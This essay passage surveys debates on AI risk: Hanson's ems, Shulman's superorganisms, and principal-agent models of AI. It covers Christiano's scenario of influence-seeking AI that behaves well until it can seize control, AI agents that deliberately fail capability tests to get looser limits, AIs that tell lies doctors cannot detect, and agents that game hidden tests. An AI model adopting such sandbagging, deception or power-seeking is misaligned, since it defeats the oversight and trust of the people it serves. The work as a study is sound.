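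Hanson doubted that such a plan could work. It requires AIs whose goals people can read and set to be among the earliest and most efficient. It also requires either that every team building AI choose good values, or that the first team to succeed choose good values and then stop everyone else. He distrusted anyone with that much power. He also pointed out that we teach children our values but are revolted when someone brainwashes a child so thoroughly that the child can no longer question them. Still, he admitted that the plan deserved to be among the options.

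### Whether machines are like children

Muehlhauser and Salamon answered the generational argument in the footnote that a reader had pointed out to Benthall. They wrote that earlier conflicts of this kind had threatened particular groups of people, while a transition to superintelligent machines could wipe out the whole species. (The footnote is number 25 in the reader's comment and number 23 in a reprint by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute.) The footnote doesn't discuss organizations, but Benthall took it to mean that a rogue AI could kill everybody, while a dominant organization would keep some people alive. He replied that such an organization would be the perfect vehicle for a rogue AI, since it would already have gathered the world's resources.

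The point about extinction is a good reply to the claim that this has happened before. Humanity survives in its children when one generation replaces another, but nothing similar follows if machines replace us, unless they carry on what we value.

Chalmers had two objections to relying on contracts, both based on the machines' much greater power. Humans might have too little to offer the machines, and the machines might have little reason to respect human law. He noted that invaders have often ignored the laws of indigenous peoples, even though both sides were human. Hanson's method would therefore still depend on the machines having the right values. The objection about law is the more serious one, because even enormous savings are worth nothing once the stronger side stops honoring them.

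Rob Bensinger, who reposted Hanson's comment on LessWrong, questioned the word "descendant". He wrote that we could call a computer virus or the design of a nuclear weapon our child, but we wouldn't then owe it what we owe our children. Someone has to show that AI is like a descendant in the ways that matter. Bensinger also rejected the comparison with brainwashing. If choosing a method that gives AI friendly goals is brainwashing, he argued, then so is choosing one that gives it unfriendly goals, since the builders determine the AI's goals either way. He is right that builders can't avoid this choice, but his reply doesn't address Hanson's fear of whoever has the power to make it for everybody.

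One of Bensinger's readers thought that Hanson underestimated how strange a machine's values could be. Human generations have disagreed about which god to worship and which enemies to kill, but none has wanted to turn the Earth and everyone on it into computer parts. Another reader said that Hanson's criticism would make sense if Muehlhauser and Salamon had been afraid of copies of human minds, which would start out with human values, but designers of other kinds of AI have to find a way to put those values in.

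### Emulations

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is about **emulations**, or ems, which are software copies of particular human brains. To make one, engineers would scan a brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that passes signals in the same way. The em would think and act much as the original person would, and somebody could talk to it and persuade it to take a job. The engineers wouldn't need to understand how the brain works as a whole, just as people can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. But without that understanding, they couldn't do much to improve the copy.

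Hanson assumed that ems would arrive within about a century, before other kinds of AI were halfway to human ability. Experienced researchers had told him that their fields had covered 5% to 10% of the distance in twenty years, and at that rate the whole distance would take two to four centuries. Scott Alexander criticized this in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). He wrote that formal surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that Hanson seemed not to have asked any neuroscientists when brain scanning would be ready. J. Storrs Hall, who writes about AI, made a similar complaint in a comment on Muehlhauser's excerpt from the book. Hall agreed with Hanson that a foom was unlikely, but expected money and talent to pour into AI as soon as it began to work well.

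Hall was right, and nobody has yet emulated a human brain. So the book looks like a poor forecast, but it is a good thought experiment about organizations. Ems have human minds but, unlike human staff, they can run fast and be copied. If a familiar problem disappears when ems take over a company, it probably came from our slow brains and the difficulty of training replacements. If it remains, it has some other cause.

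### Copied workers

A company that needs a thousand programmers could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. As long as an em earns more than it costs to rent the computer it runs on, making another copy is profitable, and each new copy pushes wages down a little. Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to at most about four times the cost of the hardware once a thousand people have become ems and engineers have found a thousand useful tweaks. He calls all the copies of one person a **clan**, and expects most of the wages to go to the thousand most productive clans, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic champions.

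At any given time most ems would be what Hanson calls **spurs**, copies that do a short task and then end, or retire to a much slower speed. In Alexander's example, a hospital saves a copy of an em surgeon after a good night's sleep. Whenever the working copy gets tired, the hospital deletes it after the operation and starts again from the rested one. Hanson thinks many ems would regard this less as dying than as forgetting an afternoon. Others would refuse, but would lose their work to those who didn't mind.

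Spurs could also help with the usual problem that a principal can't see what an agent knows. Suppose a supplier wants to prove a chemical is safe without revealing the formula. The buyer and the supplier each put a spur into a sealed computer. The supplier's spur explains the formula, the buyer's spur studies it, and the computer releases only a yes or a no before both spurs end. The buyer learns whether its own copy was convinced, but doesn't learn the formula.

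A successful firm could copy whole teams, including the working relationships within them. Human companies can lose good practices when a manager leaves, as the Indian textile mills did, but an em firm could keep a saved copy of the manager. Clans would also have reason to behave well, because if one copy cheated a customer, other customers would worry about all the rest. Clans could buy shares in the firms where their members work, so an employee would gain more from being useful than from gaming an evaluation. For these reasons Hanson expects em firms to be larger and better managed than ours.

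The ems might not enjoy working there. Hanson argues that slavery would be rare, because free ems would work for little more than the cost of their hardware and because threats are a poor way to get creative work out of people. His colleague Bryan Caplan disagreed in a debate on the blog Econlib (2016). Caplan argued that research on motivation mostly covers workers who are free to quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists weren't free, and fear drove them to build a bomb quickly. He added that an em's owner would have very accurate information about how much it could do, and so would know whom to punish. Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery, but saw no good reason to expect it for most ems.

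### Speed and distance

Ems could run at speeds from perhaps a million times slower than a human to a million times faster, at a cost proportional to speed. Hanson expects the typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as we do, so a decision that takes a human committee a week would take a committee of ems ten minutes.

Managers would run faster than the people they manage. If a manager and fifty subordinates all run at the same speed, the manager has just over a minute an hour for each of them. If the manager runs ten times as fast, each subordinate can have twelve minutes. A firm could also speed up whichever part of a project was behind schedule.

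However, distance would hinder faster ems more. People can hold a natural conversation if the delay between them is shorter than their reaction time, which is roughly a tenth of a second. For an em running a thousand times as fast, the limit is a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometers in that time, so a signal can make the round trip only if the two ems are within 15 kilometers of each other. Sending a question from New York to London and getting an answer would feel to them like at least 37 seconds, and a one-hour flight would feel like six weeks. Most ems would therefore crowd into a few very dense cities, where pipes to cool the computers would take up about half the space. Traffic wouldn't limit the size of a city as it does now, because ems could meet in virtual reality.

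Hanson expects the em economy to double every month or so. Factories today can produce machines worth as much as the ones they use in one to three months, but they can't produce the skilled workers to run them. With ems they could produce both. Caplan thinks the prediction is absurd, since something as ordinary as zoning law could stop it, and each increase in speed would meet new obstacles. Even if ems appeared, he would put the chance of monthly doubling at one in a million. Hanson answered that somebody could have said the same before farming or industry. Those transitions show that obstacles can be overcome, but they took far longer than a few months. Even if Caplan is right about growth, ems would still think faster than we do, because their speed doesn't depend on it.

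### Problems that copying doesn't solve

Em organizations would still have office politics. Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate firms and cities, with a lot of wasteful lobbying. Favoritism could get worse, because a manager who wants to promote a nephew today might want even more to promote copies of herself. If every em had a vote, a rich clan could win an election by making more copies. Hanson suggests giving faster ems more votes, but this would require closely monitoring which ems are running and how fast.

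Hanson thinks ems would also age. Their hardware doesn't wear out, but he expects minds to become inflexible as they adapt to particular work, so that an em could compete for at most a few centuries of its own time. At a thousand times human speed, two centuries pass in 73 days. A firm could replace an aging em with a younger copy, but the copy wouldn't know what the older em had learned since the two separated, and nobody could easily merge their memories. Copying would therefore help a firm more with finding skilled workers than with combining what its workers know.

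Large organizations are often worse at strategy than their smartest member, and em firms would probably do better. They could run their best strategist very fast, giving a human mind years to consider a decision that a rival has to make by tomorrow. The strategist might still never have an idea beyond human ability. In Bostrom's terms, ems would offer speed superintelligence, and many could work together, but they would not necessarily offer quality superintelligence.

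Fast organizations would be much harder for humans to control, because the slowness of today's companies helps governments keep up with them. An em government could keep up with em companies, but human voters couldn't keep up with either. During a month-long case in a human court, the em defendants would live through more than eighty years.

### Superorganisms

Carl Shulman, a researcher at the institute that Muehlhauser later ran, expected copying to change organizations much more than Hanson does. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) defined a **superorganism** as a group of related ems who are each willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Some people already hold views that would make such sacrifice easier. More than a third of philosophers in one survey leaned toward thinking that people would survive if a machine destroyed their body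 and built an identical one elsewhere.

Such a group could save an em in its most productive state, copy it for each short task, and delete each copy afterward. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best, and delete the rest. Ems who wanted to go on living would resist this. With wages near the cost of hardware, even a small productivity advantage could let the superorganisms outbid independent ems for computers until few of those ems were left.

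Deletion would also keep the group loyal. Its leaders could test one em thoroughly, by staging temptations and examining its software, and then make as many copies as they needed. Copies that live long enough might change their minds, so each would work briefly before being deleted and replaced with a fresh copy. A government could staff its army, police and bureaucracy with such copies. Shulman thought a government could use them to protect a liberal constitution or to impose a permanent totalitarian state.

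This danger differs from the one in List and Pettit's voting puzzle, which arises only when members disagree. Identical copies with the same information would all vote the same way, so you could learn the group's goals from any member. The superorganism could still be dangerous, because it could put the labor of a million people behind one person's purpose.

Shulman's example of war shows how this might weaken deterrence. In it, a country can destroy its enemy by striking first, but will lose 90% of its own inhabitants to retaliation. Ordinary people would be horrified, since each would probably die. A superorganism might accept the loss, because it could use the enemy's resources to build new hardware and replace the dead with copies. Hanson's book suggests that ems who don't fear death would still have a reason for restraint, because they would fear the destruction that war brings. But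 in Shulman's example the winner expects to gain more than it loses.

Shulman also saw a possible benefit. Rival superorganisms could send joint teams of inspectors into each other's territory to enforce a treaty. Inspectors who regularly returned to an earlier saved state would forget any military secrets they had seen. Such treaties might prevent an arms race, or stop competition from pushing ems to adopt risky changes to their own minds. The superorganisms might also combine into a single world government, which could be good or bad.

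Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. In nature and human history, he wrote, small groups often share values closely, but large ones seldom do. A team is more united than a firm, and a firm more than a nation. He thought this was because shared values are hard to maintain while the parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances. If an organization keeps resetting its ems to the same saved state, it loses what they have learned. If it uses one em for every job, that em will be worse at each than a specialist.

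Hanson also thought ordinary contracts could provide most of the benefits. Before being copied, an em could agree that the copy will end when it can't pay for its hardware. Ems who accept such terms don't need to love the organization. People with the same values can still coordinate badly, so he expected em organizations to become somewhat larger than ours rather than take over the world.

His point about specialists is convincing, and it makes a superorganism of a trillion identical workers unlikely. It is less reassuring about an army, because soldiers and police can do great harm without making many discoveries, so their leaders might gladly trade innovation for loyalty. A superorganism also would not have to cover the whole world to threaten its neighbors.

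### Whether humans would keep their property

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans couldn't compete with ems for jobs, so they would live on their investments, far from the em cities. Their share of the world's wealth would shrink, but their total wealth would grow very fast. Suppose humans start with 90% of everything, and their share drops to 5% over a year in which the economy doubles every month. The economy would then be 4,096 times as large, and humans would be more than 200 times as rich. Caplan compared them to the majority shareholders of General Motors, whom nobody pities for not assembling the cars themselves.

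This describes humans as a group. A person whose only asset was the ability to work would have no wages and nothing to invest. Hanson therefore advises people to buy assets that don't depend on their earnings, and to do it before ems arrive.

Ems would have the power to take everything humans owned. Hanson again argues that their need for a stable legal system would discourage this, and he compares humans to today's retired people, whom workers could rob but don't. Many workers also have close ties to retired people, and ems might have similar ties to humans. He recommends mixing human and em institutions so closely that ems couldn't easily attack one without damaging the other. Ems who had retired to slow speeds would also be weak and have savings to protect, which would give humans natural allies.

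Hanson acknowledges in the book that the comparison with retirement is imperfect, because we expect to grow old ourselves but ems don't expect to become human. He replies that em retirees would be vulnerable in similar ways. However, a law could easily protect retired ems and leave humans out, much as American law protected white farmers' land while the Cherokee lost theirs. Shulman's superorganisms would weaken the protection further, since copies with identical aims would have less need for property rights among themselves. Hanson says they would still need those rights against other clans, but clans could agree to respect each other's property without respecting ours.

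Caplan raised a different problem, which is that ems would live through a great deal of history in a short time. Even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5% chance of seizing humans' property, he calculated, the chance in one human year would be about 40%. That assumes around a hundred generations a year:

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

At a thousand times human speed, with 25 years to a generation, there would be only 40 generations a year. The risk would be about 18% after one year but would still reach 33% after two. The calculation also assumes that the danger never falls, although laws that had lasted a thousand em years might be safer than new ones. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic but said he had offered "a reasonable hope" and not a guarantee.

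Humans would have very little time to respond to a threat. An em political movement could spend ten subjective years winning support for confiscation in less than four days of human time.

Keeping our property wouldn't settle the conflict between generations over values. Alexander feared that employers would keep adjusting ems' minds with the equivalent of stimulants, or take control of their sense of reward, until the ems thought about nothing but work. He saw little difference between this and an economy of machines trading after everyone had gone. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that breaks, wandering thoughts and friendships help people work well, so competition would preserve much of what makes us human. He pointed out that Alexander, a full-time psychiatrist and prolific writer, was exactly the kind of person employers would want to copy unchanged.

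This gives some reason to expect ems to remain recognizable at first. But employers would keep these traits only as long as they were useful, and Hanson offered no long-term assurances. He said in MIT's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that the age of em might last only a year or two by human clocks, and that he didn't know what would come after it.

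## Whether a more capable agent serves its principal worse

A company works for its shareholders, a ministry works for the public, and an AI system works for whoever gave it the task. Economists have studied such relationships between principals and agents for half a century. Hanson finds their research reassuring about whether a principal does worse when its agent becomes more capable, and he used it to argue against a scenario of Paul Christiano's.

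### Christiano's scenario

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano described a slower loss of control than in the usual story, where a machine takes its makers by surprise. He noted that trial and error works well for goals we can measure quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try a hundred messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error helps much less in working out whether electing Alice would create the kind of society Bob wants.

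Christiano expected AI to widen this gap because it can try far more strategies than people can. Companies would increasingly profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces would reduce complaints by giving people a false sense of security. A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores poses the same problem, but AI would be much more capable than the teacher. People would correct the measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to follow. They would also be getting richer, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

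Christiano also feared that some AI systems would come to seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps programs that score well, and a program that seeks influence has a good reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to programs that do. Testing for good behavior might only teach such programs to seem well behaved. They would remain useful until a war or a cyberattack left society too weak to recover if many automated systems failed together. They would then gain nothing by obeying, and generals might find that their own forces ignored orders.

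Carl Shulman complained in the comments that this wording hid how the story ends, with robot armies that humans can't defeat. Christiano agreed that armies were an important part of the story and said they might arrive within about a year of things going wrong. He still thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid a catastrophe.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson answered in his blog post *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that an agent can earn more than its work costs, called an agency rent, when neither its principal nor rival agents can see everything it knows and does. The principal may also get less of what it wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

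Hanson found it plausible that losses from rents and from failures both grow roughly in proportion to the size of the job. Suppose a job is worth 100 to us and we lose 30 of it. A job twice as large would be worth 200 and lose us 60, so we would keep 140 instead of 70. For us to end up worse off, the losses would have to grow much faster than the benefits. Hanson read Christiano as predicting this on a catastrophic scale, and he knew of nothing in principal-agent research to support it.

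According to Hanson, economists have found that agency problems get worse when more of the agent's knowledge and actions are hidden, when luck affects results more, when the agent is hard to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Their models usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and the rents that agents gain still tend to be modest.

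Hanson's example was a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs advisers to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He suspected that the child would do better with a smarter adviser, or by choosing from a smarter pool of candidates. He concluded that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to explain why.

The phrase "all else equal" sets aside a lot here, because greater ability could affect several of the conditions on Hanson's list. An agent that writes code nobody else can follow hides more of what it does, and a million copies of one model may coordinate easily. But copies are also easy to replace, which should help the principal.

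The assumption of perfect rationality is also weaker evidence than it seems. If every agent in a model is already as smart as possible, we can't use the model to learn what happens when agents get smarter. One LessWrong reader pointed out that Hanson's statement would be true even if nobody had ever studied the question.

### A worked example

A small model shows where rents come from and how ability affects them. A principal hires an agent for a project that is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent succeeds with probability 0.4 if it makes no effort and 0.8 if it works hard. Working hard costs the agent 10. The principal can see whether the project succeeded but not how hard the agent worked, and it can't fine the agent for failing, so it can only offer a bonus *b* for success.

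The agent will work hard only if this pays at least as well as making no effort:

0.8*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 25

With a bonus of 25, the agent expects to receive 0.8 × 25 = 20. Its effort costs 10, so its rent is 10. The principal keeps 0.8 × (100 − 25) = 60. If the principal could watch the agent, it could pay 10 for the effort and keep 70.

Competition doesn't necessarily remove this rent. Suppose another agent offers to do the job for a bonus of 20. It would expect 0.8 × 20 − 10 = 6 from working and 0.4 × 20 = 8 from doing nothing, so the principal shouldn't expect it to do the work. Rivals could bid the rent away only by paying the principal in advance for the job, and these agents have no money.

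Now suppose an abler agent succeeds with probability 0.9 when it works hard, but still 0.4 when it doesn't. Effort makes a bigger difference, so a smaller bonus is enough:

0.9*b* − 10 ≥ 0.4*b*, so *b* ≥ 20

The smarter adviser's rent falls to 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8, and the child, as principal, keeps 0.9 × 80 = 72. The child is therefore better off with the smarter adviser, as Hanson suspected.

This depends partly on what the agent has become better at. Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.5 without trying and 0.82 when it tries. It is better than the original agent in both cases, but the bonus has to rise to about 31 because the agent now does well without trying. The principal keeps about 56, down from the original 60, which is a small loss and nothing like a catastrophe.

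The principal loses much more once the agent can act outside the project. If the agent that succeeds with probability 0.9 also has a 0.1 chance of seizing an asset worth 200 from the principal, the principal's expected payoff falls by 20, to 52.

| Agent | Bonus | Rent | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25 | 10 | 60 |
| Abler when it works hard | 20 | 8 | 72 |
| Abler with or without effort | 31 | 16 | 56 |
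| Abler when it works hard, and may seize the asset | 20 | 8, plus anything it seizes | 52 |

The smarter agent appeared to serve its principal better only because the model left out seizure. A 6% chance of seizure cancels the advantage of 12 if the asset is worth 200, and a 0.6% chance does if it is worth 2,000. Most models of agency also leave out seizure. They allow the agent to be lazy or take too much, but not to seize the company.

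### Advisers who took the throne

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, answered Hanson's example with cases from history. Edward V became king of England in 1483, at age twelve. His uncle Richard, the Lord Protector, took the throne within three months and probably had him killed. In 1629 the chief minister of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong 36 days into his reign. Armstrong also listed China's Guangxu Emperor, though he was 27 when the Empress Dowager Cixi confined him to his palace.

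Armstrong argued that Hanson had considered only economics, where strong institutions punish the worst behavior, and left out politics, where agents betray their principals completely if they can get away with it. If so, Hanson's conclusion depends on whether courts or rivals could restrain very capable AI systems, which Armstrong didn't think we could count on.

A reader objected that Armstrong had selected cases that ended badly. Advisers have overthrown many adult rulers too, so we would have to compare how often child and adult rulers are overthrown to learn whether a gap in ability makes things worse. Armstrong didn't make that comparison. He said he had mentioned child rulers only because Hanson had, and that his point was that economists rarely if ever count being deposed as an agency problem.

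Another reader thought Hanson was addressing the average case, while Christiano was worried about the worst case. Most advisers may serve the child well, and more capable ones may serve even better, but a single successful coup would end the child's reign. If each of a thousand AI agents had an independent 0.1% chance of a disastrous betrayal, the chance of at least one would be 63%.

Some economists have modeled agents who overthrow their principals. In *Dictators and Their Viziers*, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin studied a ruler choosing a chief minister. A competent minister is better at judging which plots will succeed, and therefore when to change sides, so a weak dictator may prefer a mediocre minister who is loyal. In their model, a smarter agent is more dangerous to its principal. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach and two colleagues are extending this work with a model in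 which the agent can try to become the principal through a coup. Gehlbach calls this a peculiar feature for a model of agency, which supports Armstrong's point that economists rarely include it.

### What the research leaves out

In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed principal-agent research to see whether it counted against Christiano's scenario. They asked Christiano whether he was predicting enormous rents, and he said he wasn't. He expected AI agents to earn ordinary rents, save them and eventually have more influence over the future than humans do. People could lose control even if they became richer, and influence-seeking systems might then use what they had gained to fight us.

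Rents don't measure this later harm. Carlier and Davidson describe an agent who spends her wages on a gun and shoots the principal. The shooting is very bad for the principal, but it isn't part of the rent. So rents could be modest, as economists say, and Christiano could still be right about the later harm.

The two reviewers also considered the older worry that a single AI might do something nobody expected. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagines asking a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It invents a chemical process that works very well but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all models of agency assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if it can't see which one the agent chooses. That assumption rules out accidents like Russell's, so we can't use these models to judge how likely such accidents are.

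Carlier and Davidson found other gaps:

- After a long search and conversations with several specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent.
- The results are fragile. A small change in the assumptions can completely change which contract is best, so a finding about salesmen may not apply to anyone else.
- Most models assume that a court will enforce whatever the two sides agreed.

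They thought the assumption about courts was often reasonable, because people would stop using AI systems that broke their agreements. This response would work if the systems broke their agreements early and visibly, but in Christiano's scenario the systems behave well until people can no longer do anything about it.

One reader noted that the reviewers said little about how they had searched for papers, which matters because so much depends on what they didn't find. The reviewers didn't dismiss the economists' approach, though, and thought new models could help estimate the rents AI agents will earn. Rents might rise if AI makes tasks more complicated and harder to monitor, and fall if cheap copies compete for the same work. An AI might also take its rent in computing power instead of money.

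Hanson answered that his critics had misstated his position. He had said only that people who think AI is radically different have to argue for that view, not that the research was strong evidence against Christiano. He had seen thousands of complaints that economic theory makes unproven assumptions, and he thought this one was no better, since the same complaint applies to theory in any field.

He also doubted that unexpected actions were a special case, since real employers are often unaware of things their employees could do. If models that ignore this were failing to explain real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to write better ones. The reviewers had heard from economists that such models teach us little, because their conclusions follow almost directly from their assumptions. Hanson replied that the same is true of supply and demand models, which are still useful.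 Carlier and Davidson granted that an accident on Russell's scale would break with past experience, which counted somewhat against expecting one. But they thought it would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence.

Hanson is right that a theory can be useful even if its assumptions are false. But the critics named the specific assumptions that rule out a disaster, and in the worked example, dropping one of them reverses the result. Hanson's point about the burden of argument is stronger against the claim that rents will become enormous, but Christiano says he never made that claim.

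### Recent models of AI agents

Economists and lawyers have since begun to apply these ideas directly to AI, so far mostly through theory and argument, and they disagree about how much of the old theory still applies. The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so paying it for good results achieves nothing. It can still fail its principal by following instructions too literally, as when an agent told to resolve customers' complaints quickly closes them unresolved. In the law review article *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, are more hopeful about the economists'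 tools. They point out that one AI often supervises others without being able to see everything they have read or worked out, which is the same lack of information that principals usually face.

Sometimes the old theory fits because a business provides the AI. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyzes customers who pay for an AI service but see only the finished answer, not which AI model the service used or how long it ran. Billing by computation gives the service the wrong incentives. In the paper's analysis, the customer instead pays a share of the result's value, and the service switches to a different AI model once its share passes a certain threshold.

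*Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies a principal who doesn't know whether its AI is loyal. Suppose a risky treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest. Doctors gain 1 for each patient they treat correctly, lose 1 for each they treat wrongly, and get 0 for each they leave alone. Without further information, they should treat nobody. They then let an AI study a trait that divides patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and the smaller group happens to be exactly the patients who need treatment. An honest AI tells the doctors to treat the smaller group, and they gain 0.4 per patient on average. A hostile AI tells them that two-thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. That also works out to 40% of all patients, which matches what the doctors already knew, so they can't detect the lie. They treat the larger group, all of whom are harmed,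 and lose 0.6 per patient on average.

With these numbers, consulting the AI is worthwhile only if it is more than 60% likely to be honest. Better information makes an honest AI more useful and a hostile one more harmful. Fudenberg and Liang propose limiting how many patients the AI can affect. If only a quarter of patients need treatment and the AI receives a trait that singles out 1% of them, it can cause at most 1% to be treated wrongly.

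*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about agents with imperfect goals. A very capable but somewhat misaligned agent may still be worth using, because it can take on problems the principal could never attempt alone. But this ability may also lead it into worse problems than the principal would have faced.

According to *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), whether tests can help depends on how an AI's loyalty changes with its ability. In the paper's model, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of a budget to spend. The AI knows the right number but wants to exceed it by some amount, called its bias. The human can't check the right number and can only limit how high the AI goes. The best limit is 1 minus the bias. An AI can hide its abilities by failing a test on purpose,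 but it can't pass a test that is beyond it.

Suppose a weak system can spend at most 0.8 and has a bias of 0.1, while a strong one can spend everything and has a bias of 0.4. The human would like to limit the strong system to 0.6 and let the weak one spend its full 0.8. But if a capability test determines the limits, the strong system will fail it on purpose to get the looser one. Bergemann and his colleagues proved that when more capable systems are more biased, testing does no better than setting one limit for every system. If more capable systems are less biased, the strong system benefits from passing and the weak one can't fake a pass, so the human does as well as if they knew everything about both systems. The theory doesn't show which case we are in.

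Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines whether markets would keep AI agents from pursuing their own goals instead of their firms'. In his model, each firm's AI pursues both the firm's profit and a score of its own, which it might raise by passing tests without doing the real work. When AI agents divert computing power to their scores, less is left for useful work, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful computing then earns more profit, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

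A shared danger can weaken this effect. Pinter assumes that diversion makes an economy-wide accident more likely. If there is a 20% chance of an accident that destroys half of all output, each firm can expect to keep only 90% of its profit. The agents' scores are unaffected, so chasing scores becomes more attractive, which further raises the chance of an accident. The same economy could therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter had no data on how much AI agents value their scores, so he asked leading AI models for plausible figures. Their central estimates implied little diversion for now. This exercise shows how Pinter's model behaves but is poor evidence about the world, particularly since the AI models were in effect describing themselves.

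### What experiments have measured

Researchers have tested whether AI agents avoid effort or cheat at their tasks, which corresponds to the bonus problem in the worked example. Their experiments don't measure how likely an agent is to seize something.

In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested whether models work for others when doing so lowers their own reward. An agent can answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or pay a fee to discover a hidden danger in another agent's case and warn it. The warning is worth 1 to the team, and the agent gets a share of that. In the simplest version, the agent earns more by checking only if its share is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. With a fee of 0.10, that means more than 45%.

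GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, followed this calculation almost perfectly. It never checked when its share was just below the threshold and always checked when its share was just above. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra also followed it closely. Anthropic's Fable 5 checked in 98% of the cases where it stood to lose by checking, although it fully understood the payoffs. It was less willing to do this in a fuller version of the game, where it almost stopped checking once the fee reached 0.15.

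Some models respond to a described reward much as a self-interested employee would, so the view that incentives can't influence an artificial agent is too strong. The result also shows that a model can be able to work out what helps the team and still not do it. It doesn't show that the models have interests of their own, because Malenfant gave them the reward as part of the game.

*Loyal Agents* (2026) tested the link between ability and loyalty more directly by training models to protect the person they work for from a party trying to exploit them. The training made the models more loyal without making them worse at mathematics or understanding stories. Training them only on mathematics and stories produced no comparable gain in loyalty. Ability and loyalty seem largely separate, at least in these tasks, so we can't rely on smarter agents becoming loyal by themselves.

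Studies of cheating have more mixed results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the features worked together, as the instructions required. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller, but it never disappeared. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

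This favors Hanson's side, with two qualifications. Zhao's team counted the whole gap as cheating, but a weaker model may honestly try to make the features work together and fail. The gap also grew with task size. Among the worst tenth of results, it was about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in program length. People give more capable agents larger tasks, so they could see more failures of this kind even as the agents improve.

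*EvilGenie* (2025) found a similar decline in cheating on programming tests as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but couldn't rule out that the cheating had only moved to harder tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, reports an increase between two models from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on one test, while R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by training V3 further with rewards for correct answers, did so in 13.9%. The survey draws no general conclusion about whether larger models cheat more, because studies count different things as cheating and give models different opportunities to do it. The DeepSeek result suggests that the method used to make a model more capable may matter as much as its level of capability.

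## Whether the argument for AI catastrophe would also condemn corporations

Most economic models of agency leave out agents who seize power, so we can't use them to judge how likely a seizure is. People who expect an AI catastrophe reason instead from the goals and abilities that very capable AI would have. Grace objected in 2022 with a parity argument that if this reasoning shows superhuman AI would destroy us, it also shows corporations would, and they haven't.

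### Grace's parity argument

Grace first set out the usual case for catastrophe. By "superhuman" she meant somewhat more capable than the most capable human, overall and not just at one task. The case has three premises:

1. Any given superhuman AI system will probably be goal-directed.
2. If so, the outcomes it wants will probably be about as bad for us as an empty universe.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will be able to take control of it, either quickly or gradually.

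She then put "corporation" in place of "AI system" and found that most of the supporting reasons still worked.

| Premise | Reason given for AI | The same reason for corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | A system that pursues an objective by itself is worth more to its owner | So is a company that pursues one |
| Bad goals | A system told only to maximize revenue might be useful for a while, then gain enough power to harm everyone | So might a company that only maximizes revenue |
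| Able to take control | It is smarter than any person, so it can gather power and resources | So is a company, at many tasks |

If the argument for AI catastrophe is sound, corporations will also very likely ruin the future. Grace agreed that the argument points to real problems with corporations, but said we don't generally consider those problems deadly to humanity. An argument that leads to a conclusion we reject "proves too much", so something in it must be wrong or missing.

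Grace anticipated the obvious replies that corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in somewhat, and that corporations may not be smart enough or coherent enough to cause a catastrophe. She answered that if one of these differences is what saves us, the original argument has to include it, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

People defend the premises of the argument for AI catastrophe with general reasons. If the difficulty of specifying good goals is enough to make us expect disastrous goals in an AI, it should make us expect them in a company too. Someone might object that the argument needs no rewriting because a premise can be true of AI and false of corporations, but they would have to say what matters besides that difficulty.

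One of the reasons is specific to AI, though. Developers give AI systems their goals through training, and a system may come out of it with goals they didn't intend. A company's goals come from people, through charters, boards and pay, while a trained system's goals might be much stranger. Grace noted that a couple of pieces of the argument don't carry over to corporations and didn't think they were integral, but this one seems more important than that.

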